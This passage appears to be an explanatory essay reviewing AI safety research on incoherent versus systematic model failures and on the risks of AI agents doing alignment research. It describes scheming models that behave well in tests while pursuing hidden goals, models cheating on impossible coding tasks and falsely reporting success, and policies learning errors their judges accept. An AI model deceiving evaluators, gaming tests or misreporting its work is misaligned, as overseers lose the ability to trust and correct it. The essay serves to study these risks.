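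Variance also groups together different kinds of failure. An agent might forget an early instruction during a long task, fail to look up a fact it needed, or resolve a conflict between two instructions differently each time. Repeating the instruction just before the critical step would help with the first problem, and prompting the agent to gather information would help with the second. The researchers accept that describing complex incoherent behaviour in natural settings is still an open problem.

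Another commenter points out that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so skilled play could count as incoherent. This objection matters little for the coding results, because two different programs that pass every test both have zero error. It matters more for the open-ended safety questions, where the researchers measured only how much the answers varied and would therefore count two different but equally good answers as variance.

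Most seriously, repeated runs can miss a model that behaves well in tests and pursues a hidden goal elsewhere. The researchers say that such a model's failures would be mostly bias, which is true of its failures after deployment. But if it gives the intended answers during testing, its hidden goal adds nothing to the measured bias, and its remaining errors may well be random. A high error-incoherence score is therefore no evidence against this kind of deception.

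### Whether random failure is safer

*The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In its example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The researchers don't claim such accidents are harmless, but people might still assume random failures are safer.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each do one task, and each has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. If the failures are independent, at least one disaster is almost certain. Now suppose instead that all the copies share a flaw, with a 1% chance that it is triggered and they all fail together. The expected number of failures is ten either way, but in the second case there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong. If a single failure would be catastrophic, independent failures are far worse.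 Shared failures are worse if society could survive ten accidents but not 1,000 copies failing at once, especially if the copies were all working towards the same goal.

Comparing several runs before acting makes random failures easier to prevent. If an agent independently drafts the same step twice and acts only when the drafts agree, a failure that occurs in 1% of drafts gets through at most once in 10,000 tries. A systematic failure appears in both drafts, so the check doesn't stop it. In an experiment with o4-mini that averaged up to 32 answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change.

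The researchers warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, because nobody can reset the world after each attempt. An agent can still redraft a dangerous command before running it, but only if someone has recognized the danger. This is difficult in long tasks, where a 0.1% chance of an irreversible mistake at each step becomes an 18% chance of at least one in 200 steps.

### Mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch

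Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that every run makes, and human reviewers may miss it too. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could happen when AI agents take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Some developers hope that each generation of agents can help show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think the resulting safety assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage them.

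Some tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a powerful system in the world. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes are ones reviewers miss. In other fields, later results often expose such mistakes. But an overly optimistic assessment of an AI system could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

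An example shows how much of this follows from selection alone. Suppose an agent's research contains 90 obvious errors, each with a 90% chance of being caught, and 10 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. Reviewers will miss about 18 of the 100. Suppose training then reduces each kind of error by the rate at which reviewers catch it, so obvious errors fall by 90% and subtle ones by 10%, leaving nine of each. Reviewers now miss about nine of the 18. The share of errors they miss has risen from 18% to 50%, but the number they miss has halved.

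Training on approval can therefore concentrate errors where reviewers are weakest and still make the research better. But reviewers could become overconfident. They would now find about nine errors, and if they assumed they were still catching 82%, they would think only two remained. The research itself would become less reliable only if training created new subtle errors, for example by rewarding arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

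Bowkis and colleagues' second argument is that an assessment can be overconfident even if every study in it is sound. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone sees the papers. An honest agent passes the test in every paper, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%.

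Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass all ten tests. The chance that a scheming agent passes everything is then

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that an agent that has passed everything is scheming is 0.101/(1 + 0.101), or about 9%. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would barely change this figure. Testing the theory would do much more.

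The logic of both arguments is sound, but the evidence for their premises is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These figures show that models produce misleading work when they cannot succeed, but not that reviewers would miss it, since the testers knew the tasks were impossible and detected the misleading work.

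The experiments on faulty rewards give better support to the claim that training creates persuasive errors. In those experiments, policies learned to produce whatever wrong answers their judges accepted, but the tasks were much narrower than research and the judge was often a small language model. Similarly, researchers have found that models' errors on short questions and judgements are strongly correlated, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how correlated the errors in AI-written research papers are. Human researchers also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

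They also expect AI agents to make mistakes unlike those of people, which reviewers may not think to look for. As an illustration, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A simple automated search would catch that mistake. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a different model could catch some of the errors that one model repeats, but it would not help with a false assumption that both models had learned from people.

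Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could replace some of these arguments with measurements. In one, a team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. In another, agents would continue real research projects whose outcomes are known to the experimenters but came too late to be in the agents' training data. The second experiment is closer to the actual worry, because deliberately hidden errors may differ from those that training produces. To test whether AI research is worse than human research in this respect, the same reviewers would also have to check human work on the same projects, without knowing whether a human or an AI had done it.
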